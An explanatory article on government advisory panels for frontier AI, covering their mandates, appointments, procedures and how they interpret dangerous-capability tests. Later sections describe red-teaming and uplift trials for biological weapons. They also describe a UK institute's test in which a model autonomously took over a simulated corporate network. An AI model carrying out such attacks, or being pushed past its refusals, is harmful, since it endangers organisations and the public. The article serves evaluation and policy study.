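# Government advisory panels on frontier AI capabilities and how they state uncertainty

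## What the panels are and what they are asked to judge

Government advisory panels on frontier AI are groups of experts whom governments or international bodies appoint to assess what the most capable AI systems can do and how much harm could result. They have no power to decide policy. One international panel grew out of the AI Safety Summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the United Nations General Assembly set up another in August 2025. Research on the questions both panels consider is young, the companies that build the systems hold much of the information, and findings can go out of date within months.

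Suppose a technology minister learns that a company will release a new model in three weeks. Testers have found that the model solves problems in virus laboratories better than most specialists do, but they cannot tell whether it would help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The minister could press for a delay or for filters that block certain requests, but this might keep medical researchers from using a tool they want without improving safety. Or the minister could let the release go ahead and find out afterwards whether the model helps people make such weapons.

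The minister is invented, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes three companies that faced similarly inconclusive evidence in 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5-Thinking with the safeguards it reserves for "high capability" models, as a precaution and without definitive evidence. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level than any of its earlier models because its testers, who had not found that the model crossed the company's threshold, could not rule out that further testing would show it did. Google DeepMind added protections after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning for chemical and biological risk. These companies were deciding about their own products, whereas a minister with the same results would know less about how the testers got them and would answer to more people for the outcome.

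Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can write code, summarise research and hold a conversation, whereas older software did a single job. The most capable systems change over time, so a year-old finding about frontier AI concerns different systems from today's. A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could cause severe harm, such as helping to build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. A capability evaluation is a test designed to show whether a system can do a given thing, and how reliably.

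Uplift is how much better people do a harmful task with an AI system than with the tools they already had. To measure it, researchers give one group the internet and another the internet plus the AI system, then compare how well they do the same task. Laws and treaties on biological weapons make the real task risky to study, so researchers often substitute a harmless one, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. According to Bengio and colleagues, earlier studies found either no uplift or a small, generally statistically insignificant one, but they had few participants and quickly became outdated as the models improved. A later study, which Anthropic published on its own technology, found substantial uplift on substitute tasks when the model ran without the relevant safeguards.

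A highly capable AI system can also provide little uplift. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, yet someone who wants a weapon must still obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out a complex procedure by hand. Some experts think those barriers remain high for novices. The panels have to judge how much danger a system adds in the world from what it does in a test. Bengio and colleagues identify this step as the primary gap in the evidence on biological and chemical risk. Five months later, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) took much the same position, stating that AI is progressively lowering the expertise a person needs to develop and use bioengineered agents, and that the actual extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

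### Four kinds of body

The "government experts" who are reported in the news to have looked at an AI model could belong to any of four kinds of body. These bodies differ in what their members can know and are free to say.

Some advisory panels synthesise research, which means they read the work of others and judge what it shows as a whole. Two examples are the group of over 100 experts behind the *International AI Safety Report* and the 40-member UN panel. Neither exists to test models, and neither recommends policy. The UN panel describes its role as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". If such a panel doesn't say whether a minister should restrict a model, that is because of its mandate, not because its members are unsure about the science.

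A testing institute is a public body whose own staff run capability evaluations. The best-known is the UK AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Staff with access to a model can tell a minister how it performed last week, which a synthesis panel cannot do. Testing institutes and synthesis panels are easy to confuse, partly because the UK institute also supplies much of the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*.

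A political task force is a temporary group that an office-holder convenes to propose what governments should do or build. The UN Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI was one. It began in 2023, proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue among governments in its 2024 final report, and then closed. In its FAQ, the UN calls the body time-bound and policy-oriented, and contrasts it with the standing scientific panel that followed.

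A regulator can give orders. The European Commission's AI Office, for example, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. According to the same UN answers, the scientific panel is not a regulator and will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy.

| Body | Type | Whom it advises | Began |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Advisory panel | Governments in the AI summit process | 2023 |
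| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Advisory panel | UN member states | 2025 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Testing institute | UK government | 2023 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Testing institute | US federal government | 2023 |
| UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI | Political task force | UN Secretary-General | 2023 |
| European AI Office | Regulator | No one; it enforces the EU AI Act | 2024 |

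None of these quite meets the needs of the minister with three weeks to decide. Testing staff can work on the model in question, but the minister cannot learn from a score how much danger the model adds. The synthesis panels address that wider question but publish only about once a year. The UN panel may also issue thematic briefs between its annual reports, which could help if its members write them fast enough.

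### The evidence dilemma

Both synthesis panels say ministers face an "evidence dilemma", in which they must either act before there is good evidence or wait until it may be too late. Bengio and colleagues write that policymakers who act early risk entrenching ineffective or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

They trace the problem to several sources. Developers cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do, or explain why it produces a given output. Companies keep much of their information about training data and internal tests private. Competition rewards releasing a model early over testing it further. Major legislation typically takes years, while the best systems improve from month to month. Ministers cannot solve the problem by waiting for evidence, because the evidence goes out of date. By the time anyone could assess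 the early uplift studies, developers had already built more capable models than the ones tested. Waiting improves knowledge of last year's systems, but that knowledge applies to this year's only to the extent that the two are similar.

The UN panel puts more emphasis on the risk of acting too late. Its executive summary says that policymakers need evidence to decide, but that by the time the evidence exists, the moment for deciding may have passed. It hardly mentions the risk of acting too soon, which the *International AI Safety Report* spells out each time it discusses the dilemma. The two statements are not independent findings, because the UN panel's chapter on governance cites the *International AI Safety Report* for the point, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs that report and co-chairs the UN panel. The UN panel does add that the dilemma is "serious but not insurmountable",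 and it lists ways to shorten the lag, including harder tests, research into the inner workings of models, and monitoring of systems after release.

Neither statement settles which mistake is worse. For the minister, that depends heavily on which one can be reversed. A company that runs the model on its own servers can add filters a month after release or remove them again, but if it publishes the model's weights, the numerical settings that anyone can download and run, nobody can recall them. The same inconclusive test is therefore a stronger reason to act early when the company plans to publish the weights, even though the evidence is no better.

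### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

*Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash and colleagues, 2003) gives a widely used account of what makes expert advice effective under such conditions. It drew on more than 30 case studies, according to the summary in *Volcano alert level systems*, and argued that efforts to apply science to decisions are more likely to succeed when they increase their credibility, relevance to the decision (which the paper calls "salience") and legitimacy at the same time.

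Credibility is how far an audience believes a panel's findings to be competent and honest. Relevance is how far the findings bear on the choice the decision-maker faces. Legitimacy is how far those affected accept the panel's make-up and procedure as fair. *From regional climate models to usable information* defines credibility slightly differently, as conformity with scientists' own standards of plausibility and technical adequacy. The difference matters because a finding can satisfy every specialist and still fail to convince a parliament. The same paper treats information as usable only if it has enough of all three qualities. If that is right, a panel cannot make up for too little of one quality with more of another.

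Making a report more legitimate can also make it less relevant. Drafts of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* went to outside specialists, then to nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. Such broad review gives governments on several continents a reason to accept the report as fair, but it takes time. The report appeared in February 2026 and covers evidence published before December 2025. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, by July 2026 the newest systems could handle tasks two to three times as long as any in the report's evidence. A small group working in private could have given a minister more recent findings, but fewer countries would have had reason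 to trust how it reached them.

Cash and colleagues also observed that experts and decision-makers differ on what counts as reliable evidence, a convincing argument and a proper statement of uncertainty. To a scientist, "we could not rule it out" is a careful description of a test result, but a minister may read it as a warning or as a reason not to act.

Their evidence comes from sustainable development, so only their distinctions carry over to AI, not a measured effect. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* has already applied nearly the same three (quality, relevance and legitimacy) to health advice. Credibility is particularly hard to maintain in AI because, as the UN panel notes, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. An audience that trusts the panel completely may still doubt the data companies gave it.

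### Credibility and political influence

Advice has political influence when it changes a decision, rather than just earning praise or citations. Researchers need to measure influence separately from credibility because the two can vary independently. A minister may fully believe a panel's chapter on biological weapons and still leave a model unrestricted for fear of driving an employer abroad. Another may think the panel alarmist but act anyway because the opposition keeps quoting it. Researchers can measure credibility by asking an audience whether it finds the panel competent and honest, but to measure influence they have to find a decision and work out whether it would have gone differently without the advice.

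A government's citation of a panel's report is weak evidence that the panel influenced its policy. The companies that added safeguards in 2025 did so because of their own tests, and the *International AI Safety Report* described those decisions afterwards. If a government now required the same safeguards and cited the report, it might only be copying what the industry was already doing.

The launch of the UN report in July 2026 raises a similar problem. The panel may not prescribe policy, but António Guterres, the Secretary-General, may. UN News (2026) quotes his message to governments as "do not wait", and in the press release that the United Nations (2026) issued with the report, he urged leaders to act on the shared evidence "without delay". The panel had left open a dilemma that he publicly resolved in favour of speed. If governments act, anyone crediting the panel will have to separate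 the effect of its findings from that of his appeal.

The same distinction, between credibility and influence, applies to the central dispute about these panels. Some hold that a panel earns trust by being candid about uncertainty. Others hold that such candour invites delay, as when tobacco companies used inconclusive studies to hold off regulation. Both could be right, since candour could make a panel more credible and still weaken its influence on policy.

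## Setting the mandate, the appointments and control of the text

A panel's freedom to write candidly about uncertainty depends partly on terms its founders set before the experts first meet. These terms cover how long the panel will exist, what it will study, who will sit on it, who controls the wording of its reports and what governments must do when they receive one. The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report started on very different terms, and the European Union chose another set for its scientific panel of independent experts. The EU panel advises the AI Office on general-purpose models under Article 68 of the EU AI Act and can send it a formal warning about a particular model.

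| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Capabilities and risks of advanced AI | General-purpose AI models |
| Who chooses the experts | General Assembly, on the Secretary-General's recommendation | The chair chooses the writers; governments nominate advisers | European Commission |
| Who has the last word on the text | The panel | The chair | The panel, under rules agreed with its secretariat |
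| What the recipient must do | Hear the report at an annual dialogue | Nothing | Nothing, though a warning may lead the Commission to investigate |

### Lifespan, evidence and scope

Governments can agree on a temporary panel more easily than a permanent one, because a government that comes to dislike its work can let it lapse. The International AI Safety Report began as a temporary commission from the UK government to Bengio, and it continues only as long as its sponsors want another edition. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025, according to the UK government's page on the project's procedures, *International AI Safety Report*.

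A standing panel can correct its earlier findings and build a record that outsiders can check. The UN calls its panel a standing mechanism, but the founding text leaves open whether it will continue. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, gives forty members three-year terms and allows the Assembly to decide during its 82nd session, which opens in 2027, whether to continue the panel's terms of reference. The present members' terms run until February 2029. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, the next annual report will inform a meeting in May 2027, so the members will be writing it a few months before the governments that read it consider the panel's future. A review date lets governments end a panel that is no longer useful, but it also gives the members a reason to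 avoid offending governments in that report.

Both synthesis panels work from other people's research. While governments were negotiating the UN panel's terms, CCIA (2025), an industry association, argued that the panel should draw on existing studies rather than start its own, because this would be cheaper and fit the time available. The argument is reasonable but incomplete. Forty part-time experts cannot run a laboratory, but relying on existing studies also suits AI companies, because a panel that runs no tests has less reason to demand access to their models.

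A panel confined to synthesis depends on whatever evidence others choose to produce. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, point out that the UN panel warns about developers assessing their own systems but bases many of its claims about capabilities on evidence from developers and groups close to them. They want the panel to explain how it corrects for this. A synthesis panel can do that, and it can list what nobody has studied, but it cannot collect the missing evidence itself.

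Scope is a harder choice. A panel restricted to severe risks can study them in depth and recruit the relevant specialists, as the International AI Safety Report roughly did. The UN panel must cover opportunities, risks and impacts together, partly for a political reason. A report on only biological weapons and cyberattacks would offer little to a government mainly worried that its citizens have no access to AI. When the General Assembly appointed the panel, China's representative urged it to treat building countries' capacity as a "core issue".

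The panel's mandate is so wide that it has little room for any one subject. The United Nations panel's July report covers seven domains in 36 pages, excluding the summary and references. Security shares a three-page chapter with computer systems and the environment, although the overview also discusses frontier models and AI agents. The minister with three weeks to decide would find little there about virus laboratories. Yet Tucker and colleagues complain that the report gives too much prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and too little to the harms of systems already in use. They attribute this to method, not bad faith, because the panel did not explain how it ranked its topics. Such a wide mandate requires someone to rank them, but the resolution does not specify who.

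The founders set one firm limit, the exclusion of military matters, and tightened it during the negotiations. The June 2025 draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) applied the limit only to the resolution itself. The July draft extended it to the panel's activities, and the Assembly kept that wording. The panel has since concluded that malicious uses of chemistry and biology fall outside its mandate to the extent that they concern the military domain. It may therefore ask whether a model would help an amateur grow a pathogen, but not whether the model would help a state weapons programme. The exclusion probably made the resolution easier for military powers to accept. Readers who don't know about the exclusion could mistake the panel's silence on state programmes for reassurance.

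### Appointments

The UN Secretary-General had to hold an open call and recommend forty people to the General Assembly. Over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Under the resolution, no more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and none could work for the UN. The final list had 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. The limit on nationality helps the panel's legitimacy, but it leaves the United States and China, whose companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, with only four seats between them.

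Governments disagreed about how much say they should have over the panel. Tony Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN. He writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that these countries wanted a bigger role in nominating experts and a limited way to give the panel administrative guidance, and that the Global North fiercely opposed any route for government influence. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General had to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees but could choose others.

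The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus in August 2025, but six months later the United States demanded a recorded vote on the appointments. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favour and two against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Newsday called the approval overwhelming, which is fair for the votes cast, but 72 of the 193 member states recorded no vote.

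The American representative objected to the panel itself, calling it a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, alleging links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not oppose one person without withholding its support from the other 39. Voting on each name would have solved this but created a worse problem, because governments could then have traded candidates or rejected critics one at a time.

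The International AI Safety Report separates its writers from the people who represent governments. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, the secretariat handles recruitment, but the chair has the final decision on who joins the writing group. Governments and international organisations nominate members of a separate advisory panel, who comment on drafts but do not write them. This lets the chair choose writers for their expertise and work quickly. It also makes the report depend heavily on the chair's view of who counts as an expert, and on the UK government, which picked the chair.

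In the EU, the Commission selects the experts itself, so it can match them closely to the AI Office's technical work without bargaining among 193 states. But this also means the Commission chooses the people who may have to tell it that it has missed a dangerous model.

### The secretariat

The experts have other jobs and meet occasionally, and the secretariat holds the draft between meetings. In its first three months, the UN panel met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online, so its support staff had much to coordinate.

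Oweke recalls that governments did not want the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat. UN agencies compete for mandates and donors' money, and governments wanted to limit them to logistics and administration. They preferred a secretariat staffed from across the UN system, and the resolution has wording to that effect. The Office nevertheless coordinates the secretariat, with help from other agencies. Tucker and colleagues object that the Office has its own policy mandate and ask for a firewall between it and the scientific work.

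The panel has a partial safeguard over its text. Three people from the United Nations University help to draft and edit its reports, and they answer to the panel on matters of content. But they must follow the secretariat's timelines and coordination requirements, so the secretariat can still decide how long the members have to argue over a finding. A fully separate staff would be safer, but the resolution provides for support only "within existing resources".

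Staff from the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, collate the advisers' comments on the International AI Safety Report, coordinate the resulting edits and advise the chair on how to make the report suitable for policymakers. People from a testing institute know the subject far better than general administrators would, but some of the staff who sort other governments' comments work for the British government. The chair's authority over the text limits the damage this could do, provided he sees the comments themselves as well as the summary.

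The EU panel's secretariat has an unusual formal power over the panel's rules of procedure. Under Article 8 of Implementing Regulation 2025/454, reproduced in the European Union's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), the panel adopts these rules by simple majority, but only on a proposal from the secretariat and with its agreement. The review of the rules, required at least every two years, also needs the secretariat's agreement. If the secretariat answers to the Commission, as the staff of EU expert groups normally do, then the Commission can veto the rules of a panel that advises it.

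### The last word on the text

The best-known model for an international scientific panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research. Its scientists write the reports, but government delegations must approve the summary for policymakers line by line before publication. Officials are far more likely to read this summary than the chapters behind it. The benefit of this procedure is that a government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dispute it later in a negotiation.

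Line-by-line approval is slow. An IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years, and Oweke writes that approval has grown harder as climate change has become more politicised. The process also tends to weaken the text, because any delegation with something to lose from a sentence can hold out for a milder one. Tucker and colleagues consider line-by-line approval the IPCC's most serious independence problem. Experts keep responsibility for the scientific conclusions, however, so the bargaining mainly affects the summary.

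An AI panel could not keep to that timetable. At the rate of progress that the UN panel cites, the software tasks that leading systems can complete would double in length at least ten times within one IPCC cycle. But drafting and review take up much of the cycle, so a panel could in principle work faster and still ask governments to approve a short summary. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed a similar arrangement, in which an advisory council could revise the wording of the UN panel's reports by a two-thirds majority. The council would aim to approve the final report by consensus but could fall back on the same majority, and the report would note dissenting opinions. No single government could then block a finding, but a large enough bloc could still rewrite one, and requiring a majority would not make diplomats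 better judges of technical evidence such as a virology test.

The General Assembly gave governments no such role. The panel states that it had full discretion over the content of its July report, and according to the UN its findings are not subject to UN review or approval. The panel's statement partly answers Tucker and colleagues, who considered it unclear whether states could filter the text. It is much less clear how the members settle disagreements among themselves. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, described this as deliberate caution and said the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus.

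Nobody outside the UN panel can tell what share of its forty members counts as broad consensus. Oweke attributes this to the negotiations, in which governments could not agree on detailed operating principles and settled for a vague resolution. The IPCC's member governments write its rules of procedure, but the UN panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs must write their own. At the vote to appoint the panel's members, the UK's representative asked them to agree on and publish how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion. In July, Tucker and colleagues were still asking for a published method and a stated threshold for consensus.

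The omission affects how a minister can use the report. If it contains no finding on whether a certain type of model helps novices to make weapons, the minister cannot tell whether no evidence exists or whether twelve members read the evidence differently from the rest. These situations call for different decisions. The panel says its mandate includes documenting disagreement as well as consensus, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that excludes whatever divides the members.

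Putting a chair in charge at least makes it clear who decides. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, published by the UK's technology department (DSIT, 2024), gives its chair, Yoshua Bengio, "ultimate responsibility". He and the secretariat try to bring disputing members to consensus, and the procedures allow dissenting views to be noted. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) credited the project with accomplishing a great deal in a short time, and having one person who can end an argument must have helped. The political weakness of this arrangement is that a government can dismiss a finding it dislikes as Bengio's opinion, which would be harder if its own delegation had approved the sentence.

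### What the recipient must do

The UN panel reports to governments, but no state has to reply. The panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days, and its co-chairs may update the General Assembly up to twice a year. Its findings can feed into later negotiations only indirectly. The co-chairs of each Dialogue write a summary of it, and those of the second Dialogue will then consult governments on shared priorities, taking account of the summaries. If the Dialogue's co-chairs leave a finding out of their summary, it could easily go no further. Governments don't have to respond formally to the International AI Safety Report either.

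The EU panel has a stronger instrument, the qualified alert, under Article 90 of the AI Act. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Members of the panel come to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with "systemic risk", the category that carries extra duties for the company behind it.
2. They write a reasoned alert. It must name a contact point at the company and describe the facts and the panel's reasons. The panel may add other relevant information, including what it has gathered on its own initiative.
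3. The panel adopts the alert under its procedures. Its rules must cover voting, including a "silence procedure", in which a text normally passes unless a member objects before a deadline.
4. The panel sends the alert to the AI Office.
5. The Commission may then use its powers over general-purpose models, once it has informed the European AI Board, on which the member states sit. It can demand documents, evaluate the model itself and require the company to reduce the risk. In a serious case it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market.

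Under Article 90, the Commission "may" investigate after an alert but does not have to. If it does, it must first inform the Board, which is the only duty the article attaches to an alert. An alert still makes inaction harder to defend, because the Commission can no longer claim that nobody warned it.

No qualified alert appears to have become public by early October 2026. This is weak evidence that the panel has not sent one, since Article 90 does not require anyone to announce an alert. It is even weaker evidence that no model has raised concerns, because the Commission can also investigate without an alert.

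Founders could go further and require the government to give a reasoned public reply within a fixed time. This would help researchers measure a panel's influence, because each reply would record which advice the government accepted and why it rejected the rest. The objection is that a government that must reply in public will care more about what the panel writes. It may try to influence the appointments or ask to see drafts, and the panel may start writing findings that are easy to accept.

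### Signs that a mandate is failing

The UN panel was new and had only about three months, so it could reasonably publish a report before it had written all its rules. It will not have that excuse for its next annual report, in 2027. If that report also lacks a definition of consensus, the members probably either cannot agree on one or do not want to be bound by one.

A lack of recorded dissent would be another bad sign, because forty experts from 37 countries ought to disagree about frontier AI. If successive editions record no minority view, the drafters are probably leaving out whatever the members dispute, and readers will take the remaining text for the whole state of knowledge.

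The UN panel released its July report five days before the Global Dialogue opened. This left delegations without AI specialists, which the panel is supposed to help most, little time to prepare questions. The panel's thematic briefs are not tied to that date, though Oweke notes that they undergo less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The panel's open-ended list of topics for the briefs includes the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, but not dangerous capabilities. If a company released a model that alarmed its own testers and the panel published nothing for months, the mandate would have failed ministers, however good the next annual report was.

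If the European Commission opens investigations into frontier models on its own initiative while the panel sends no alerts, that would suggest either that the experts are not seeing what the AI Office sees or that they do not expect an alert to make any difference.

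## Testing for dangerous capabilities and reading the results

Members of a synthesis panel need to know how outside testers got their results to judge them, because the choice of task or the time allowed can change a score considerably.

### From a threat to a finding

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had announced that month, had taken over a simulated company network from start to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the test in enough detail to follow the finding from the original concern to the published conclusion.

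Testers first have to narrow a general fear to a threat they can test. AISI wanted to know whether a model could carry out a whole attack, moving from machine to machine through a network, which takes human experts hours to weeks. AISI already ran shorter exercises called capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model had completed an expert-level challenge before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at that level 73% of the time. However, each exercise tests only one skill, and a real attacker has to combine dozens of steps.

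A test task has to resemble the threat without causing harm. AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to do it. In biology, the substitute task can be far simpler than the threat. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) asked Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no experience of laboratory biology to make *E. coli* bacteria produce a test peptide. Because a safe substitute always differs from the threat, testers have to argue that the difference is small enough to ignore.

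Next, the testers need access to the model. AISI says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, but it can get an unreleased one only from the developer. The results depend on which version the developer provides and whether the safeguards are on. If a model refuses to help, the testers learn how well its refusals work, but not what it could do for someone who got round them.

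The testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. They choose its instructions, its tools and how many tokens (short words or parts of words) it may process. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The model's performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker who used more tokens would probably get better results than the testers did.

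Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. This comparison shows progress between the models but not uplift, because no human attackers took part.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems on its own, once someone had given it access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, because the simulation had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. Summarising the result as "AI can hack companies" would leave out the size of the target, the weak defences and the access the attacker already had.

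### What each kind of test can show

| Test | What the testers do | What a result can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Put a fixed set of questions to the model and mark the answers | How the model's knowledge compares with that of experts or earlier models | Whether anyone could act on the answers |
| Long agent task | Give the model tools and a goal, then let it work alone | Whether it can finish a long piece of work, and how often | How it would cope with defences or untidy conditions |
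| Expert red-teaming | Ask specialists to get harmful help out of the model | That a particular dangerous answer is obtainable | How much the model adds for a typical user |
| Controlled uplift trial | Assign people at random to work with or without the model | How far the model changes what those people achieve | What other people or newer models would achieve |

Benchmarks are cheap enough to run on every new model. On a multiple-choice version of the Virology Capabilities Test, leading models score around 52% and experts around 22%, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). But specialists wrote the questions in technical language, and a novice using the model might not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer.

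Red-teaming is good at finding danger and bad at ruling it out. One specialist who extracts a workable recipe has shown that the model can supply it, whereas ten who fail may not have tried the right approach. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, make a related point, that red-teaming alone cannot show whether a model helps non-experts in general. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

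Uplift trials come closest to answering the minister's question because they measure what people achieve. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement the evidence does not always support. A model that confidently gives wrong advice can leave a novice worse off than a search engine would.

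These tests can give different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. In the same month, a trial in a physical laboratory found no significant difference between novices with and without AI. Both results can be right, because the on-screen problems required only an answer, while the laboratory tasks required participants to produce living cells or a working piece of DNA.

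Gupta and colleagues, who worked for Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, asked non-experts to plan attacks using either a model or ordinary internet search. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Some plans written with the model contained expert-quality instructions, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons. The model may have added little to a good plan if the person who wrote it could have found most of it online.

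Speed also matters to a minister with three weeks to decide. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do by themselves. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that running METR's set of agent tasks takes one to two weeks or more. The laboratory trial took eight weeks, and its results appeared six months later. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says that such trials cannot fit commercial release schedules and proposes a separate series, ideally one every six months, to check whether benchmarks predict what people can do. That seems the best use of such trials, because a minister could then read a new model's benchmark score in the light of the latest one.

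### Three runs out of ten

Ten attempts at a simulated attack are not many. A model that completes three might complete far more or far fewer than 30% over thousands of attempts, and that long-run share is its true rate. A standard way to calculate a plausible range is the Wilson interval. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of *n* attempts, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

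For a 95% interval *z* is 1.96, which means that intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. With three successes in ten, the formula becomes

(0.3 + 0.192 ± 1.96 × √(0.021 + 0.0096)) ÷ 1.384

and the interval runs from about 11% to 60%.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the same attack in six of ten attempts. That gives an interval of about 31% to 83%, which overlaps widely with the earlier one. Intervals can overlap even when the true rates differ, so it is better to test the difference directly. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this large would occur about 37% of the time if both versions had the same true rate. AISI would have needed roughly 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise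 from 30% to 60%.

Saying that the model's success rate had doubled in a month would therefore overstate the result. AISI had other reasons to think the newer version was better. In three of ten attempts, the newer version completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had solved before.

A run of failures leaves a similar doubt. Claude Opus 4.6 had ten attempts at the 32-step attack with the full token budget and never completed it. A model with a true rate *p* fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce ten straight failures at least 5% of the time is

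p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 26%. "The model could not do it" is therefore accurate for those ten attempts but unsafe as a general claim.

If the minister asks whether Mythos Preview can complete the attack at all, a single success is enough to answer, but ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often it would succeed. Even the bottom of the range, 11% per attempt, is worrying if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, because ten independent attempts would produce at least one success about 69% of the time. On a defended network, the first failure might alert someone, which the simulation could not show.

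The result also matters for open-weight models, which anyone can download. In July 2026 AISI found that GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model it had tested in this field, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. If that gap holds, a panel that publishes once a year may report that an attack requires a model whose access a company controls, when people can already download one that can carry it out.

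### A trial with no significant difference

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of its kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that block dangerous requests. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence.

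The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of those rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter of what it would be without AI, and also with AI more than doubling it.

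"No significant difference" means that chance could easily explain the gap between the groups, though a trial with thousands of people might still find a real difference. Too few participants in either group finished for this trial to detect one reliably. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%.

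To use more of the data, the researchers pooled results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. They chose this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so it deserves less weight than a result specified in advance. Still, the AI group also did better on other measures. It grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

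A panel could reasonably conclude that the models of mid-2025 more likely than not gave these novices a modest benefit, and probably did not triple their success on a typical task. The panel would still have to decide how to express "more likely than not" in official language. It would be wrong to write that AI provided no uplift, or to report a 40% improvement without the interval.

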